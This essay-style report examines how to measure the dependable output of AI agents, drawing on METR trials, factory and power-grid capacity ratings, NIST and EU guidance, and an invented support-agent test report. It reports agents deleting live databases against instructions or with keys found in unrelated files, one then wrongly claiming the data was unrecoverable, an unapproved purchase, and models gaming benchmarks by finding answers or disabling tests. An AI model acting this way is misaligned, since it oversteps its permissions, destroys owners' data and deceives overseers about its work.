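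METR's screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR (2025) said it considered these poor self-estimates a more reliable finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold more widely.

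The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, ten original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

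An 18% cut in time per task would let a developer complete about 22% more tasks, but neither follow-up result rules out zero effect. METR regards both as weak evidence and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably added to this. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

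The follow-up had another problem that matters more for capacity. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they struggled to say how long either task had taken. Suppose an agent runs for 30 minutes and needs ten minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking. A developer who waits for it spends 40 minutes on the task, while one who looks after other agents in the meantime spends ten. Factories record machine time and labour time separately because one worker often tends several machines. With agents, waiting reduces output only when the person has nothing else to do, but checking always takes someone's time. In OpenAI's internal records, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help, which suggests that the time people spent on agents' work was still considerable in 2026.

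Surveys give much higher estimates than the trials. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to be worth less. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. A manager who planned staffing around a threefold gain in speed would be relying on the kind of self-report that was wrong even about the direction of the effect in 2025.

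### What users worry about

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* is a much larger survey and covers all kinds of use. During one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to SmarterX, 26.7% named hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and unreliability as a concern, more than named any other, and 22.3% named jobs and the economy. Yet 81% said that AI had already helped them make some progress towards their goals. Many people therefore find a system useful without being able to depend on it.

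The survey shows that unreliability matters to users, but it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate, because everyone in it had a Claude account and chose to take part. More fundamentally, people can complain only about errors they notice. One user quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* had lost hours of work to hallucinations, a loss of output that a capacity figure could include. A user who unknowingly passed on a false statement would have had nothing to report, although the consequences could be worse. If models made fewer mistakes but those mistakes were harder to notice, complaints could fall faster than the harm.

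### Lost output and damage

Outages, waiting and checking all reduce the number of acceptable results, so they fit the capacity model. Some failures instead destroy or spend what a company or person already had.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that offers programming tools online. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, after Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It then said the data could not be restored, but this was wrong.

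In a smaller case in February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking for confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed.

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent had been working on a routine problem in a test environment and used an access key it found in an unrelated file. Railway, which hosted the database, later restored the data.

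OEE cannot reflect the harm from such events because its lowest possible value is zero, which is the value for an idle machine. An agent that deletes a database leaves its owner worse off than if it had been idle all day. If the support agent saves staff 26 hours a day and one day deletes records that take 400 hours to rebuild, the rebuilding cancels out more than 15 days of savings.

The category a loss belongs in depends more on whether someone can undo the action than on the size of the loss. Operator's purchase was small, but Fowler had not agreed to it. Lemkin could restore the database, so most of the loss became time, which a capacity figure can include. Without a working backup, the same deletion could have ended a business.

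The boundary between lost output and damage is also less clear than these cases suggest. A bad answer is lost output if a checker rejects it, but it may cause damage if it reaches a customer who acts on it. An outage can also cause damage. If an agent stops after refunding an order but before cancelling the delivery, the customer gets both the money and the goods. Similarly, a power cut at a factory can ruin a batch of metal that is halfway through a furnace.

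One response is to estimate the loss from damage and subtract it from the value of the output. This works for small, frequent losses. If an agent made one unwanted $31 purchase per thousand orders, the cost would be about three cents an order. It fails for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate their rate well enough. If the support agent ran for 90 days without deleting anything important, its true rate of such deletions could still be as high as about one a month, at the 95% confidence level. At 400 hours lost per deletion, the expected loss could be anywhere from zero to 13 hours a day, and 13 hours is half of what the agent saves.

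### Separate safety limits

A plant manager would probably reply that factories solved this long ago by keeping safety out of their capacity figures. When a metal press injures someone, the stoppage lowers its OEE, but the injury is recorded separately. US regulators, for example, use the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Factories also set safety limits that apply regardless of lost output. For example, a light curtain stops the press as soon as a hand breaks the beam.

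AI systems can have similar limits, and companies have added some after accidents. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones. Railway changed its software to delay deletions like the one that hit PocketOS, which gives people time to reverse them. Such limits work best outside the model. Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything, but this depended on the model recognising that it should ask. A payment system that refuses every charge without the customer's approval would have stopped the purchase even though the model didn't ask.

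These limits reduce output, and effective capacity should reflect that reduction. If 5% of the support agent's 882 requests need a person to approve a refund, at one minute each, approvals take about 44 minutes a day. A vendor that measured the agent's output with approvals switched off would report a capacity that the company couldn't safely use.

A separate accident rate, like the one factories use, is harder to calculate for AI systems. Factories know how many hours their employees have worked, but public accounts of AI incidents rarely include the number of sessions that went well. The three cases above show that such failures happen, but not how often. Companies that run agents log every action, so they could report unauthorised deletions, payments and messages per million actions of each type. They would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, or a company that reports incidents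 thoroughly would again look worse than one that reports few of them.

The dangerous parts of a press stay in the same place, so engineers know where to put the guard. But an agent with broad access can reach a database by a route nobody considered, as the PocketOS agent did with its access key. Limiting what each key can do solves much of this problem, because the limits apply whichever route the agent takes. These limits can't prevent harm from words alone, such as the support agent wrongly telling a customer that a refund deadline has passed.

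## How a dependable figure could be reported

Companies that buy AI systems have no standard figure for how much acceptable work a system will deliver. Electricity grid planners have such a figure for power plants, even though generators break down without warning and wind farms stop when there is no wind. Planners need it to know how much each plant will contribute when demand is highest.

### How grids rate power plants

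A power plant's nameplate capacity is its intended output at full load, in megawatts (MW). For a wind or solar farm, this is the output under ideal conditions, such as high sun on a clear summer day, so it is a design capacity. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output over a period divided by what it would have produced at nameplate capacity throughout. Operations textbooks would call this ratio utilization. A 100 MW wind farm could produce at most 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, so if it produces 306,600, its capacity factor is 35%.

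The capacity factor is a poor guide to dependability. A gas plant that runs only on the coldest evenings might have a capacity factor of 5%, but the grid can count on nearly all of its output on those evenings. Planners can rate such a plant by its unforced capacity:

unforced capacity = installed capacity × (1 − forced outage rate)

The forced outage rate is the share of time that breakdowns keep a power plant from running when the grid needs it. A 100 MW plant with a rate of 8% counts as 92 MW. Planned maintenance doesn't reduce this figure, because owners can schedule it for months when demand is low.

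If breakdowns stop the plant completely, 92 MW is only its average output, because it produces 100 MW for 92% of the time and nothing for the other 8%. The rating is useful because a grid has many plants, and most breakdowns are independent. Fifty such plants would supply 4,600 MW on average, with a standard deviation of about 190 MW, or 4%. For a single plant, the standard deviation is 29% of the average. A company that relies on one AI agent is like a town with one power plant, so it needs to know how the agent performs on bad days as well as on average.

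Wind and solar farms need a different rating, because the weather affects many of them at once. The usual one is effective load carrying capability (ELCC), which dates from 1966. Planners calculate the probability that the grid will run short of power. They add the new plant to the calculation, which lowers that probability, and then raise demand until the probability returns to its original level. The extra demand is the plant's ELCC. If the grid risks running short only after sunset, a solar farm without batteries has an ELCC of zero, whatever its capacity factor.

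| Plant with a nameplate capacity of 100 MW | Output that planners would count on |
|---|---|
| Gas plant with an 8% forced outage rate | 92 MW |
| Offshore wind farm | 14.7 MW |
| Onshore wind farm | 9.0 MW |
| Solar farm | 1.2 MW |

Great Britain's grid operator suggested the wind and solar figures for 2020/21. They come from a measure similar to ELCC that compares each plant with an imaginary one that never fails. For 2023/24, the operator suggested only 12.1 MW for offshore wind. Such a rating can fall even if the turbines are as good as before, because new wind farms tend to be idle at the same time as existing ones. It can also rise because of other plants. In California, planners expected wind's rating to increase from 14% of nameplate capacity in 2023 to 22% by 2026, as new solar farms shifted the riskiest hours into the evening, when the wind is stronger.

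A company could rate the invented support agent in a similar way, by working out how many more requests the agent would let it promise to answer without missing deadlines more often. A price rise that leads to extra complaints brings more requests and harder ones. On such a day the agent gives about 639 acceptable answers instead of its average of 706, so the lower figure is the better guide to how many staff the company needs. A second agent built on the same model would add less than the first, because it would tend to fail on the same requests. Like Wu and Negi's measure for wireless channels, the rating would depend on how much risk the company accepts.

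California's regulators rate some power plants themselves and let owners rate others. They use effective load carrying capability (ELCC) models for wind and solar farms, and production records for plants that produce both heat and electricity. Owners of conventional plants can assess their own capacity, up to the maximum power of the unit. A meter records what each plant delivers, which reduces the risk of letting owners do this. No meter can count an AI system's acceptable answers, so an outside rating is both more necessary for AI systems and more expensive.

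### What evaluators recommend

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released voluntary draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and that it is mainly for technical staff but also written with procurement in mind. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST had listed no final version among its updates by early December.

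The draft already contains some of what a dependable figure needs. It distinguishes variation between runs of the same test item from variation due to the choice of items, and it notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst case. But it treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In its comment on the draft, Princeton University argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because they show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. It also asks evaluators to report worst outcomes and the severity of failures, and to state whether a result is meant to justify using a system to assist people or to replace them, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist people but not to replace them.

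The Princeton researchers were recommending their own reliability measures, so they had an interest in the outcome. But their case for repeated runs is strong even without those measures. A buyer who saw only one run per task would have thought GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 about equally dependable.

The comment also points out that NIST's risk management framework already has a suitable definition of reliability, taken from an international standard. A reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Effective capacity needs the same information, namely an acceptance standard, a period and the operating conditions.

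A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than the usual ones. The report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Buyers need to know the second, because their customers will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

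Nine countries and the European Union have also published joint advice for outside testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends running each item several times, using the average to show typical performance and worst-case statistics to judge risk. It also recommends recording which company hosts the model. The advice is less useful for companies that use agents, because it doesn't cover the particular difficulties of testing agents or how to interpret results.

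### What EU law will require

EU law will require a published figure for some AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, part of its online guide to the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists accuracy among the limits of performance that those instructions must describe. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, providers must also explain what circumstances could change the accuracy, how long the system should last and what software updates it needs.

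These duties have not started yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to write detailed standards. Regulators will then presume that a provider who follows them complies with the parts of the law they cover.

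Until then, providers can interpret the word "accuracy" in many ways. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is right about 950 applicants, so its accuracy is 95%, but it is useless. A provider could also declare the result of its best run, although the European Commission's *Recital 74* refers to the "expected" level of performance, which fits an average better than a best result. Most customer support agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so their buyers would have to ask for a figure themselves.

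Developers could publish some of the necessary figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. These figures could include the number of times the developer ran each task, the average and worst results, pass^k and the computing budget. A buyer still needs a separate report on the system as installed, because the buyer's effective capacity depends on their own requests, tools and acceptance standard.

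### An invented report

Suppose the company with the support agent picks 300 requests at random from the past month and runs each one five times in a copy of its order system. Staff grade all 1,500 answers. The company also records 30 days of live use. All figures in this example, including those in the company's report, are invented for illustration.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Support agent, with the exact model version, prompts, tools and hosting company |
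| Operating conditions | One month's requests, 40% of them difficult, at normal daily load |
| Acceptance standard | Staff would send the answer without editing it |
| Best result | 920 acceptable answers a day (92% of 1,000), with tuned prompts and no faults |
| Dependable result | 706 acceptable answers a day on average, and at least 610 on 28 days out of 30 |
| Acceptance rate for a single run | 80% (95% confidence interval: 76% to 84%) |
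| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 64% (95% confidence interval: 59% to 69%) |
| Delay | 95% of answers within 50 seconds, 99% within four minutes |
| Review time | Three minutes per answer |
| Severe failures | None in 1,500 test runs, and one refund to the wrong customer in 26,460 live requests |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or on any change of model, prompts, tools or host |

The report gives an interval of 76% to 84% for the acceptance rate on new requests. Of the 300 requests tested, the agent succeeded every time on 192, failed every time on 30 and had mixed results on 78. Treating the 1,500 runs as independent would give an interval of 78% to 82%, which is too narrow for new requests because five runs of one request provide little information about any other. That interval is also wider than necessary for predicting a repeat of the same test, which would probably give between 79% and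 81%.

The company can also use the breakdown to improve its results. If the 30 requests that always failed have something in common, such as an order paid for with two cards, staff could handle all requests of that kind. The agent's acceptance rate on the remaining requests would then be 89%.

The number of severe failures needs its own line because the test is far too small to measure it. Even if 1,500 runs produced none, the true rate could be one in 500, which would be nearly two a day. The live records give a better but still imprecise estimate. One wrong refund in 30 days is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one every three years to five or six a month.

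### Which reader needs which figure

A manager who wants to know how much work the agent will take off the staff should use the average of 706. Someone deciding how many people to have on duty should plan on 610, because the average would leave the team short on about half the days. The pass^5 figure matters for repeated work. If an agent prepares the same kind of sales summary every weekday and one bad summary spoils the week's accounts, 64% is a better guide than 80%.

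People who assess dangerous capabilities need to know what a model can do at best. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a program that breaks into a particular computer. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one may be enough. An average of 1% would make the model look harmless. This is why METR (2024) advised evaluators to test the version of the model or scaffold that performs best.

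The peak also depends on how many attempts are allowed. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, and can usually try again. Someone who follows faulty instructions in a laboratory may lose weeks of work and expensive materials with each failure, and may not know which step was wrong. Evaluators therefore have to choose a realistic number of attempts for each danger and report it with the score. For harm that requires a long series of correct steps, they also need to know how dependable the model is.

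Measuring a peak properly takes effort because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of test items and reporting the score from another. Otherwise, evaluators may tune the prompt to the quirks of the test and overestimate the model. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score. It also asks evaluators to state whether the model's safeguards were on.

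Assessors need to know a model's peak ability, but they need a dependable figure for its safeguards. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and its mistakes are independent, a person who sends 100 different versions of a request has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The filter's average performance is therefore the wrong figure for a developer to report alongside the model's peak ability.

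Neither figure measures how much the AI adds to what a person could do with an ordinary internet search. Researchers study this by comparing people with and without access to a model, and they call the difference "uplift". NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for such studies until 22 February 2027.

### Gaming the report

A vendor that wrote its own report could choose easy requests or a lenient acceptance standard. The simplest protection is for the buyer to select the requests and have its own staff grade the answers. The vendor also shouldn't see the test requests in advance, because it could tune the system to them.

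Public bodies could do this for buyers who can't. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support AI testing during procurement. Blind tests prevent a vendor from preparing for particular questions, but they measure a model under the tester's conditions, not the buyer's.

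The AI system may also cheat without the vendor's help. Models have found benchmark answers online, used solution files that testers left behind and disabled tests that their code would have failed. The International Network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and reading the records of runs, using another model to search them when there are too many for people to read.

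A contract could pay the vendor for each accepted answer, which would remove the reward for an inflated rating. The vendor would then have a reason to argue about what counts as acceptable, so the two sides would need to agree on the standard first.

### The cost of testing

Grading 1,500 answers at three minutes each takes 75 hours. The agent saves the company about 26 hours of staff time a day, so the test uses up roughly three days of savings. A smaller test would run all 300 requests once and repeat only 100 of them four more times, leaving staff with 700 answers to grade in 35 hours. The interval for the acceptance rate would be hardly any wider, but the interval for pass^5 would widen to 55% to 73%.

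A company that needs only the average should grade 700 different requests once each. This also takes 35 hours, but it narrows the interval for the acceptance rate to 77–83%. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the company wants to know whether the same requests keep failing, for example before it decides whether to allow retries.

Cost is a serious objection for small buyers. A shop with 20 requests a day would save only about 36 minutes of work a day with this agent, so the full test would use up four months of savings. The shop would have to rely on a report from the vendor, an outside tester or a larger company with similar customers.

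### Customers who differ

A report from another company is useful only if the shop can adjust it for its own mix of requests, which it can do if the report gives a separate figure for each type. The support agent's acceptance rate is 95% on routine requests and 57.5% on difficult ones. If only 20% of the shop's requests are difficult, it can expect 87.5% overall instead of 80%.

This adjustment works only if both companies mean the same thing by "difficult" and "acceptable". Power planners don't have this problem, because a megawatt is the same for every customer. In the ShellBench dinner task, agents passed 29% or 91% of the time depending on whether the answer had to name its supporting files. A report could give the acceptance rate under both a strict and a lenient standard, so readers can use the one closer to their own.

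Companies with unusual needs will have to design their own tests. NIST published a draft method for this in August 2026, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The more closely a test fits one company, the harder it is to compare the result with anyone else's. A shared format would preserve some comparability even when the tasks differ, because readers could see the conditions, the standard and the number of runs behind each score.

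### Frequent updates

The report could become impractical if it expired every time the model changed. If the vendor updated the agent every month, staff would spend 75 hours a month on grading. Instead, the company could run the same 300 requests once after each update, which takes 15 hours to grade, and compare the answers with the earlier results. This would usually detect a fall of five percentage points in the acceptance rate. Using the same requests makes the comparison nearly twice as precise as using new ones, because differences in difficulty between requests cancel out. The company would still need to replace some requests each time, or the test would gradually stop resembling its current work.

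Vendors can help by announcing changes and keeping the old version available while customers test the new one. These steps wouldn't protect against faults like those of August 2025, when Anthropic's servers gave worse answers although the model was the same. So the invented report also expires after 90 days, and a company that depends heavily on the agent should test a smaller sample every week.

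AI models are updated so often that one may be replaced before anyone has a full year of records for it. Power planners rarely have this problem, because they can rate a wind farm using many years of weather records, and a turbine built this year responds to the wind much as last year's did. A company that installs an AI support agent in June has no evidence of how it will handle the returns that follow Christmas, so it would be wise to keep extra staff available for that period, even if the agent's summer figures are excellent.
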